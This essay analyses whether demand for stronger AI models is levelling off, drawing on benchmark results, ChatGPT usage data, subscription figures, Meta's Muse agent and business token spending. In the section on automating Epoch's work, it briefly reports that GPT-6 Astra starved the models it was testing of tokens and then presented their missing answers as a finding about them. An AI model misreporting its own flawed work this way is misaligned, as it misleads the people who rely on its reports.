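The figures do conflict with another part of Hao and Merrill's theory, in which revenue grows equally through higher prices and through more tokens. For revenue to grow 3.5-fold a year, the price of a token would have to rise by nearly 90% a year (√3.5 ≈ 1.87). Zhu found that the average list price rose by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, although the models on sale became much more capable. That average gives every listing equal weight, so it may not show how the price of the best model changed. Still, if developers have been earning their money back, they have probably done it mostly by selling far more tokens. A stronger model can help with that too,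 because customers may give it longer tasks that use millions of tokens.

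## How much valuable work is still beyond the best models?

Customers have a reason to pay for a stronger model only if they have valuable work that present models can't do well enough. High test scores don't show that this work has run out. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model of the same name scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. Yet the best models of late 2026 still often fail when judged by whether a client or an employer would accept the result.

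### How a coding test wore out

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see.

The best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. To find out why, OpenAI, which published the benchmark, had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In one, the tests look for a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name will fail.

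The models' training data also included some of the answers, because developers train them on public code. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one problem and its official fix when the testers gave it only the problem's ID.

If none of the 82 faulty problems could be solved without such help, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%. Digital Applied (2026) reports that a public leaderboard listed Anthropic's Fable 5 at 95.0% by June 2026. Some of the 82 may have been solvable without help, but a ten-point gain at the top of this scale is poor evidence that a model has become a better programmer.

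OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. By October 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5 had reached 99.4% on a second version of the benchmark, according to Scale Labs' leaderboard. The best models have very little left to gain on well-described faults whose fixes can be checked automatically.

### Work that somebody has to accept

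Cognition, which sells AI coding tools, designed FrontierCode to test whether the maintainer of an open-source project would merge a model's code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) argues that models can already write correct code and that the open question is whether they write good code. In the version described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, hidden tests check that a fix works, and graders use maintainers' criteria to judge whether it breaks anything else and follows the project's conventions.

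Cognition launched the FrontierCode 2.0 benchmark in October 2026. In November, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1% on it, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. Models that are almost perfect on SWE-bench Pro evidently still write a lot of code that a maintainer would send back. Cognition selects hard problems, so a company's everyday bugs may be easier.

GDPval, from OpenAI, covers office work more broadly, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations (Arora, *GDPVAL*, 2025). One sample task, on the website of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, is to draw a stage plan for a band, with every microphone and monitor speaker labelled. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In September 2025 they rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as the professional's or better 47.6% of the time (Axios, *Bots are elbowing out humans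 in skill at office work*, 2025). By December GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%. That figure is a year old, and current models probably score well above it. Artificial Analysis now uses the tasks to rank models against one another, which is useful for choosing a model but doesn't show how often its work would match a professional's.

The Remote Labor Index gives a much lower estimate of what AI can do. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on Upwork and include 3D models, animated advertisements and floor plans. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost the client $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Three evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equal to the freelancer's. In October 2026, the leaders were Opus 5.5, with 21.25% of projects accepted (51), and GPT-6 Astra, with 20.83% (50).

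GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Results depend so much on which work a test includes that nobody can give a single figure for the share of work beyond a given model. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that both tests use well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks, so even a perfect score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job.

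### How long a task can be

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an agent completes at a given rate of success. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizons for 50% success as four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The actual horizon for Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. At 80% success, the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 was about four hours.

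These figures understate the progress in one respect. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than two-minute tasks. Going from 30 minutes to five hours therefore took a much larger gain in capability than going from three minutes to 30, though both are tenfold increases.

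METR's newest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily train a model on work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, but good judgement is harder to reward automatically.

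A 12-hour horizon in software also doesn't mean an agent can do every 12-hour job. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as projects get longer. Models still fail to transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

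### New work, or old work made easier?

A rising average could mean that a new model does familiar jobs slightly better, or that it does jobs its predecessor couldn't. The table compares successive models from the same developer. AutomationBench covers business workflows. GDP.pdf consists of questions about long professional documents, and an answer earns no credit unless it meets every criterion. The GDP.pdf scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026).

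| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Opus 4.6: 4.17% | Opus 5.5: 21.25% |
| AutomationBench, OpenAI's figures | GPT-5.6 Sol: 18.1% | GPT-6 Astra: 41.4% |
| AutomationBench, Artificial Analysis's version | GPT-5.6 Sol: 60% | GPT-6 Astra: 69% |
| GDP.pdf | GPT-5.6 Sol: 28.2% | GPT-6 Astra: 33.2% |

OpenAI's figures for AutomationBench, which Vellum reproduces, imply that Astra completes more than twice as much of this work as Sol. In Artificial Analysis's version, the gain is only nine points. A buyer's estimate of what the upgrade was worth would depend heavily on which result they used.

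The set-up also affects results on the Remote Labor Index. The first agents could spend up to $30 on a project. Later ones had $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second agent criticised their drafts. Some of the improvement may come from the larger budgets and the critic. Still, the rise from six accepted projects for the best agent at launch to 51 is too large to dismiss, and earlier agents had failed nearly all of those 51. Freelancers had already completed every one, so the projects were new work for AI but not for the economy.

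Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, show how a model can improve a lot without taking over any new work. They gave models regular tasks from their own research organisation and graded the results as they would an employee's. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, which was still below the quality needed to hand over a task. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens to finish, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models.

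One task, making a basic chart, had already been removed because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two newer ones in its title, and none met the employee standard.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI output on over 6,000 text-based job tasks, collecting more than 60,000 evaluations. They found that AI improves gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. This is compatible with buyers handing over a task only once AI does it well enough. If thousands of tasks improve gradually, a few reach that threshold each month, and each buyer sees a jump in the tasks that matter to them.

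Controlling robots is closer to a new kind of work. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that frontier models couldn't control a humanoid without separate, pretrained control software. That November, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested language models on ten household and industrial tasks using a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic found that results depend heavily on how the model is connected to the robot.

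Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) provides a more consistent series. On five robot benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in three months. But robots are still slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. A 61% success rate in simulation is also far too low for a robot that has to carry glasses.

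### Mathematics and demand that nobody had expressed

In October 2026 OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, usually with one prompt per problem, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *New Math from OpenAI*. The company published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. About 45% came with proof code that a computer can check.

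Mathematicians had wanted answers to these questions, but no university was trying to buy hundreds of solutions at once, so a survey of customers in 2024 would have missed this use of AI.

This kind of demand doesn't necessarily bring in money, because anyone can use a published proof for free. The field's best-known prizes, the seven Millennium Prizes, are worth $1 million each, so together they would cover less than a thousandth of a $10 billion training budget. OpenAI can earn more by selling access to the model. A mathematician who would never have hired an assistant might pay for a subscription, and a shipping company could use the same ability to find a better schedule, keep the method to itself and save fuel every day. The 372 results are good evidence that users gain from more capability, but they don't show how many companies could benefit in this way.

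### Is the remaining work worth selling to?

These scores don't by themselves show that there is much demand for better models, because the tasks that remain may be few. The best pass rate on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 professional tasks, is 45.9%. But people who build tests look for tasks that models fail, so the failure rate doesn't measure the share of the economy's work that models can't do. The Remote Labor Index is better evidence of demand because its projects are jobs that clients actually bought, and models still can't complete about four in five of them. The index also leaves out physical labour and work that involves talking to clients, which together employ a great many people.

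It may also be hard to sell AI for the remaining work at a profit. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project in the index, each of the 15.8% that evaluators accepted would have cost about $950, compared with the $633 that freelancers charged on average. Actual costs were lower, since most projects stayed under the limit, but a client would also have had to pay someone to reject the failures. METR ran a similar comparison on a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people spent about $2,500 for each 1% improvement, and AI was cheaper only for budgets below a threshold that ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. GPT-5 made no real progress, but the later GPT-5.5 did, so greater capability opened up some paid work there.

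The sceptic's other explanation for why AI doesn't do more is access and trust. In a real workplace, a task often depends on other people, and its goal may change halfway through. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from the companies' own data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Extrapolations from METR's tests gave task lengths more than 30 times as long. This is partly because an expert who knows the code works faster than the people METR timed.

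In the later runs of the Remote Labor Index, each agent had all the client's files, more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours, so lack of access can't explain the failures. Among the first agents' failures, 45.6% involved poor quality and 35.7% involved incomplete work. A more capable model could fix both problems.

Trust also depends partly on capability. For one floor-plan project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. An automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%, so a client can't yet leave the checking to another AI. A more reliable model would need less checking, but a hospital whose lawyers forbid any outside model to read patient records still couldn't use it for that work.

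## Do ordinary users gain from stronger models?

People who use a chatbot at home are the AI customers most like phone buyers. They still gain from stronger models in some tasks, such as reading a label in a photo, but they mostly ask for things older models could already do fairly well. Only about one in twelve ChatGPT users pays. The rest get better models without buying anything, so their demand can't level off the way phone sales did.

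### What people ask for

For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used a language model to classify about 1.1 million messages from consumer accounts. Nearly 80% of the messages sought practical guidance (such as a workout plan), information, or help with writing. In about two thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change their own text. Tutoring and teaching, which counted as practical guidance, made up about 10% of all messages, and computer programming made up 4.2%.

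OpenAI has since published a longer series based on the same instructions for classifying messages. The table combines figures from Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026) and Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data*.

| Share of consumer messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
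| Seeking information | 16.7% | 20.2% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Related to work (any topic) | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Demanding technical requests have shrunk to a small share of the total, but their number may not have fallen. Chatterji and colleagues found that work-related messages fell from 47% to 27% of all messages in the year to June 2025, while rising from 213 million to 716 million a day. The newer data also leave out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and some programmers have probably moved there from the ordinary chatbot.

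Similarly, PYMNTS's *AI Becomes a Daily Habit* surveyed 3,497 American adults in January 2026 and found that 34% used AI for a few mostly simple personal tasks, alongside their usual search methods.

### Which requests need a stronger model?

In 2023, GPT-4 could already shorten an email or explain how to bleed a radiator, and a newer model won't give the user a much better result. The same is probably true of most editing, translation of everyday text and how-to advice. This is a judgement, because neither set of usage data shows how an older model would have answered the same requests.

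Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate that Americans gained at least $97 billion from generative AI in 2024, beyond what they paid for it. The estimate measures what people gained from having a chatbot at all, with the models available that year. Someone who would hate to lose their chatbot may not care whether it runs on the latest model.

Some everyday requests are harder than they look. In November 2026 OpenAI released a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for ordinary conversations on its paid plans. In the company's own tests, it scored 71.7% on understanding images, up from 47.4% for GPT-6, and followed 78.1% of especially difficult instructions, up from 62.5% (Exame's *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026)). Better image understanding could greatly help a person with a nut allergy who photographs the small print on a packet. Because OpenAI chose difficult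 instructions, the improvement on a typical request is likely to be smaller.

Tutoring is another case where capability may matter more than users realise. A student who asks about osmosis because they don't understand it usually can't tell when the explanation is subtly wrong. A more accurate model would help that student, but they would have no particular reason to pay for it.

### Do users choose stronger models?

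Before GPT-5, anyone who wanted ChatGPT to reason at length had to pick a reasoning model from a menu. In August 2025, just after GPT-5 came out, Altman said fewer than 1% of free users and only 7% of subscribers to the $20 Plus plan had been using such a model on a given day. GPT-5 came with a router that automatically sent harder questions to a reasoning model, and the shares rose to 7% and 24%. The earlier shares were low partly because the menu gave subscribers confusing names like "o4-mini-high" and free users had only limited access to reasoning.

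That December, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a summary of a report in Wired, attributes the decision to a fall in daily use, because people preferred a quick answer to a better one. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* emphasises the cost savings. Both explanations are plausible, since reasoning uses more computing power and, as The Decoder noted, can take several minutes. The free users may well have liked the better answers, but not enough to wait for them. To find out whether they value capability itself, OpenAI would have to give some of them a stronger model that was equally fast.

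People notice when a model changes. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but brought it back within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for it, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them liked GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style, and wanted more time to move creative work to a new model. When the company retired GPT-4o for good in February 2026, users protested again, partly because they found its successor cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026)).

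By then just 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but only paying customers could select it. If that percentage refers to the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, it means about 800,000 people, or roughly 2% of those who had the choice. They cared enough about which model they used to protest in public, but they wanted an older, less capable one.

Blind comparisons are a fairer test because voters don't know which model they are judging. On the website Chatbot Arena, a person enters a request, sees two anonymous answers and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings, and a model rated *d* points above another should win a share of votes equal to

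1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A model with a 50-point lead wins 57% of votes, and one with a 100-point lead wins 64%. So a model well ahead in the rankings can still lose more than a third of its contests with a weaker one. Voters also respond to how a model writes. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which took second place. The version it released to the public ranked far lower.

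### Who pays, and for what

In July 2025, about 35 million people, or 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, paid for the $20 or $200 plan (Business Standard, *ChatGPT likely to have 220 mn paying subscribers every week by 2030*). By December 2026, more than 100 million of its more than 1.2 billion weekly users were paying (Mediasat, *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents*, 2026). The second figure includes business accounts, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but consumer subscriptions have clearly grown.

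Part of the growth comes from new chatbot users. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) puts the share of American adults who use ChatGPT at 44% in February 2026, up from 34% a year earlier, though the wording of the question changed. The share was 19% among people aged 65 and over, so there are still many potential first-time customers.

Some subscribers also pay for things other than capability. ChatGPT Go costs $8 a month in the United States and offers more messages, image creation, file uploads and memory than the free plan (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Brings Subscription Tier and Ads to US*). Go users get the same model as free users, Luna, which is the fastest and cheapest in its family (OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*). OpenAI projected that tens of millions of subscribers would downgrade to Go in 2026, according to Muppidi's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers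 to 122 Million This Year*.

The number of subscribers can therefore rise while fewer people pay for a better model. In an invented example, a company starts with 35 million customers paying $20 a month for its stronger model, and ends with 30 million paying $20 and 70 million paying $8 for a weaker one. Its subscriber count almost triples and its monthly revenue rises from $700 million to $1.16 billion, but five million fewer people pay for the stronger model.

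These figures don't fit well with Weinbach's view that almost every user would pay $20 a month for a near-guarantee of a correct first answer. Many people who use ChatGPT for free live in countries where $20 is a lot of money. Others could easily afford it and presumably find the free model right often enough.

### An agent built on cheaper models

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Muse can shop, book appointments and fill in forms, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It ran on Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 model, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Launches Personal AI Assistant Designed To Handle Everyday Tasks*.

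Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, had expected Meta's Muse app to fail. He thought people would be reluctant to give Meta access to their email, and that a company with a better model could make the app obsolete, since Muse Spark was not a frontier model. A few weeks later, he withdrew the objection about the model because the app worked quite well. It had fewer than a million daily users at the time, which is not many for a product that Meta was promoting hard.

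Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that Muse had since grown to more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada, and that about a quarter used it every day (Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*). That is around 2.5 million daily users, still a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's.

A cheaper model makes a free agent much easier to afford. Kantrowitz reports that Muse Spark costs $1.25 per million tokens read and $4.25 per million written, compared with $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. An errand that reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 would cost about $1.68 with Muse Spark and $15 with Astra. If 2.5 million people each ran one such errand a day, the yearly bill would be about $1.5 billion with Muse Spark and $13.7 billion with Astra. Meta's actual costs are presumably below its list prices, but Zuckerberg described Muse as expensive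 to run even with the cheaper model.

Weaker models can evidently do some agent work well enough for consumers, but probably not all of it. The success of Muse doesn't necessarily contradict Weinbach's objection that smaller models break down on agent work, because Weinbach was discussing different models and a harder task. Weinbach's examples in Fast Company Middle East were Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6, in versions small enough to run on people's own computers, whereas Muse Spark runs in Meta's data centres. The article says users turned to such small models as the big AI companies raised prices and tightened limits. Weinbach said they fail at "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and leaves the AI to write it, which is harder than booking cinema tickets.

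Weinbach also argued that people come to regret settling for an adequate version of something they use every day. Azhar compared the extra capability to an 8K television, which most viewers can hardly tell from a 4K one. The comparison fits a short email better than an errand such as booking tickets, because the user will soon notice if the tickets are for the wrong night.

Meta kept improving its models anyway. Five weeks after the launch, it released two that it called frontier models for agents (Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026)). At first they were available only through Meta's developer service and coding product, but Keverenge's *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) describes them as a way to make the Muse agent considerably more capable. Zuckerberg plans to keep Muse free for most people and charge for the most advanced models.

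Agents may give ordinary people a reason to care about error rates. Shopping is the most common use of Muse, and more than a quarter of its users average purchases above $200. Suppose a stronger model cuts wrong purchases from 3% to 1%, and each wrong purchase costs the user $50 in return fees and wasted time. The stronger model saves an average of $1 per purchase, so a $20 monthly subscription pays for itself only if the agent buys at least 20 things a month. Few households would need the stronger model for shopping alone, but someone who also let an agent handle their bills or insurance claims might.

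### Upgrades without a purchase

Someone who wants a better phone has to buy one, and Americans now wait about 29 months before replacing theirs. Chatbot users often get a new model whether they want it or not. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after releasing it (OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). In August 2026, it moved free accounts to GPT-5.6 Luna and gave them unlimited text messages (Digital Trends' *ChatGPT enables unlimited chats on free accounts and upgrades to newer models*). Chatbots therefore have no replacement cycle that would lengthen if users lost interest in upgrades, and a new model's use by hundreds of millions of people is weak evidence of how much they value it.

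When free users get a stronger model, the provider pays for it. If a stronger default model cost an extra ten cents a month for each of 1.1 billion free users, the provider would spend about $1.3 billion more a year. It would have to recover that from advertising, new subscriptions or customers who would otherwise have left. OpenAI began showing adverts to free and Go users in February 2026 and gave high infrastructure costs as the reason (The Decoder's *ChatGPT now shows ads to free and Go users*).

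Saturation among consumers would therefore show up in the provider's decisions as well as in sales. Subscriptions to the plans with the strongest models would stop growing, even if Go kept attracting customers. The published total of 100 million doesn't separate Go subscriptions from those to the plans with the strongest models.

Providers would also give most people a cheaper model and lose few of them. OpenAI has already made its cheapest models the default for free users, but this is ambiguous evidence because a default model can become cheaper and more capable at the same time. Haiku 4.5, a small model, matched the older and more expensive Sonnet 4. A clearer sign would be a provider that could afford to offer a better model but saw no benefit in doing so.

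If models were already good enough for ordinary users, competition would shift to features, speed and habit, much as disk drive makers began competing on size and reliability once their drives held enough data. Some of this is happening. When GPT-6 came to ChatGPT, its main new feature was answers with interactive maps, charts and buttons. Answers that needed a web search also began 44% sooner on average (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*). Zuckerberg wants Muse to become more useful as more people and businesses join, which is partly why Meta doesn't charge everyone from the start (CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). Habit already seems strong. Americans who used ChatGPT and installed Claude in early 2026 spent only 5% less time on ChatGPT the next month, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes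 Shape*.

Habit could also increase the demand for capability, as Azhar predicted. After six months on ChatGPT, people send about 50% more messages a day and try twice as many kinds of task (Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English*). But the new tasks may be no harder than the old ones. Someone who starts with recipes and moves on to birthday poems and packing lists doesn't need a stronger model. Azhar's prediction would have more support if long-standing users moved to the more capable models at a higher rate than newcomers with similar incomes.

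## Do businesses pay for the strongest models?

Businesses usually choose their own AI models, and a growing number pay by the token. Their spending is therefore better evidence of what capability is worth than the habits of chatbot users, who often get upgrades for free. Most of the money still goes to the strongest models. In October 2026, four flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 69.5% of model spending among the American customers of Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company. But many companies also send routine work to cheaper models. From August to October, Ramp's customers bought many more tokens while their total spending hardly grew.

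### How much does price matter?

OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models from different companies. *State of AI* (January 2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of its traffic, found that price was only weakly correlated with use. Models that cost 10% less had about 0.5% to 0.7% more use. If this is read as a price elasticity, it is at most 0.07, so a company that cut a model's price by 10% would lose more than 9% of its revenue from that model.

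That reading could be wrong, because expensive models are usually better, and their quality can hide the effect of price. Suppose a strong model at $10 and a weak one at $1 each sell a billion tokens. Price would seem to have no effect, even though the strong model might sell three billion if its price fell to $5. The study is good evidence that many developers pay for quality, but it doesn't show how a price cut would affect sales.

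The earliest users of some models also stayed with them far longer than later users did, which the study calls the Cinderella "glass slipper" effect. Perhaps those models were the first to do some job well enough for these users, who then had little reason to keep looking.

Cheap models have since taken a much larger share of usage on OpenRouter. Open-source models processed 34% of its tokens in January 2026 and 65% in June, according to a Citi note cited in *Rising AI costs drive businesses towards cheaper models* (Soni, 2026). But developers who use a marketplace to compare models probably care more about price than most corporate buyers do. A cheap model can also process most of the tokens while accounting for little of the spending.

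### Fable's first month

Ramp handles payments for more than 70,000 organisations, so it can see what they pay AI companies. Its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, publishes the results in a monthly letter. The August 2026 letter, *Cracks in the AI thesis*, covered the first month of Claude Fable 5, which Kharazian considered the best model on the market. Fable made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models, so a Fable token cost them about twice as much as a token from Anthropic's other models ((11.4/6) / (88.6/94) ≈ 2.0).

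Kharazian concluded that Fable had shown the limit of what businesses will pay for AI. That is a lot to infer from one month. Large companies often test a model before they let staff use it, and many of the customers who passed over Fable were buying Anthropic's Opus, another very capable model, so they had turned down only one improvement at one price. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable and cut the price.

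OpenAI's flagship at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 25% of OpenAI tokens and 23% of the spending, so a Sol token cost slightly less than the average OpenAI token. Ramp doesn't explain this odd result, but the figures suggest that businesses will use a flagship heavily when it costs them nothing extra. Even so, Fable brought in about three quarters as much money as Sol in July.

### Share of tokens and share of spending

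Two sets of figures for frontier models seem to conflict. In September, *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that their share of use among Ramp's customers had fallen from 53% in early August to 45%. In November, Ramp reported a share that had risen from 67.7% to 69.5%.

The difference comes from how the two letters define the share. Ramp's September letter, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, gives the share of tokens that went to Opus, Fable and Sol. It was 45%, below the August peak but above its level at the start of July. Ramp's November letter, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), gives the share of spending and adds GPT-6 Astra to the list of models.

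A company can send more than half its tokens to cheaper models and still spend most of its money on frontier models, because frontier tokens cost more. If frontier models account for 45% of tokens and 67.7% of spending, their tokens cost about 2.6 times as much on average as those from other models ((67.7/45) / (32.3/55) ≈ 2.6). This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from slightly different dates.

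Ramp defines frontier models fairly broadly. It includes Opus, although Anthropic sells Fable as a stronger model, so the 69.5% covers each company's top models and not just the best model available.

More than 200,000 teams send requests to AI models through a gateway run by Vercel, a web hosting company. Vercel found that Anthropic led in spending on the gateway in April 2026 despite its higher prices, while Google led in tokens used.

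### What companies pay for a token

List prices vary widely. The table shows what developers charged in mid-2026 for a million tokens of output, the text a model writes. The figures for GPT-5.5 and Opus come from The Daily Upside's *‘Modelmaxxing’ Replaces ‘Tokenmaxxing’ for Firms Grappling With AI Costs* and the rest from Fortune (2026). The last three models are Chinese.

| Model | List price per million output tokens |
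|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | about $25–30 |
| Kimi K3 | $15 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $0.87 |

Businesses pay far less than this for an average token. Ramp's *How much do AI tokens cost businesses?* divided what customers paid in April 2026 by all the tokens they used, both input and output. A million tokens cost 7 cents with GPT-5-nano, a small model, and $1.42 with GPT-5.5. The average across all models was 72 cents.

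Most of those tokens are text that the model reads, which costs less than text it writes. An agent also sends much of the same text again at every step, and developers charge much less for text that their servers have recently processed and stored, or "cached". Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, with a 90% discount on cached text. If an agent uses a million tokens, of which 900,000 are cached, 90,000 are new and 10,000 are written, the bill is $0.90 + $0.90 + $0.50 = $2.30. Without caching, it would be $10.40.

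Discounts also mean that some businesses pay less than the list price. Pylon, which sells AI for customer support, estimated that it had received about $1.6 million worth of free tokens from one supplier in 2026, according to World Journal's *開藍寶堅尼買牛奶？*, a Chinese-language account of companies trying to save money on AI.

These averages depend heavily on method. Ramp's later price series peaked at $1.15 in March 2026, while State of AI's *Tokens Got 75% Cheaper. Companies Blew Their AI Budgets Anyway* (2026) attributed a figure of about $2.50 to Ramp that July. Changes within a single series are therefore more reliable than its absolute level.

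Zhu's comparison of list prices also shows that more capable models still cost more in 2026, though the premium had shrunk since 2024.

### Using a cheap model for most of the job

Model routing lets a company pay that premium only for the requests that need a stronger model. In July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that companies were keeping their contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic but sending easier work elsewhere.

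The coding company Cursor tested AI models by having them build a web browser from scratch. World Journal reported that the job cost just over $10,000 with GPT-5.5 alone and $1,339 with a combination of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Cursor's own model, Composer. Cursor recommends having a top model plan the work and a cheaper one carry it out. The reported costs don't show whether the two browsers were equally good, and Cursor has an interest in recommending Composer.

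Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, has published a test in which models produce legal documents. A model passes a task only if its document meets every criterion that experts wrote for that task. Harvey and Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, ran 100 of these tasks with several set-ups. In one, the open-weight model GLM 5.1 did the work and could call Claude Opus 4.7 for advice whenever it was unsure, which it did less than once per task on average.

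The last two columns of the table are calculated from the results. The final one includes an assumed $200 worth of a lawyer's time for checking each of the 100 documents.

| Set-up | Tasks passed | AI bill | AI cost per pass | Cost per pass with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 alone | 12 | $121 | $10 | $1,680 |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 14 | $954 | $68 | $1,500 |
| GLM 5.1, advised by Opus 4.7 | 18 | $368 | $20 | $1,130 |
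| Kimi K2.6 with extra training on such tasks | 15 | $84 | $6 | $1,340 |

The combination cost about 60% less than Opus alone. Its lead of four tasks in 100 could easily be chance, and Fireworks has an interest in the result because it sells the hosting and training that did well here. But the saving is too large to dismiss, and it helps explain why customers might buy fewer frontier tokens yet not be satisfied with a cheap model alone.

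Including the cost of checking changes the ranking. GLM alone has a much smaller AI bill than Opus, but it costs more per usable document once a lawyer has to read every document, because more of its documents are unusable. All four set-ups failed at least 82 tasks. A stronger model that passed 40 tasks would reduce the cost of checking to $500 per usable document, so a law firm could pay a high price for it and still save money.

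Routing adds costs because someone has to test which model can handle which job, and test again when the models change. Deepak Dhanak, co-founder of the software start-up Rocket, told Financial Express that the work of running open models yourself could cancel out the savings on tokens.

The practice seems to be common among large companies. IDC found in late 2025 that 73% of about 100 respondents used or were testing AI-driven routing, according to The Daily Upside. In another IDC survey, 47% of 260 decision-makers at American companies with over 1,000 employees said they used Chinese models for at least one purpose. In August 2026, only 6.4% of Ramp's AI-buying customers paid for platforms that offer open-weight models. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because companies can get such models in other ways and Ramp has many smaller customers.

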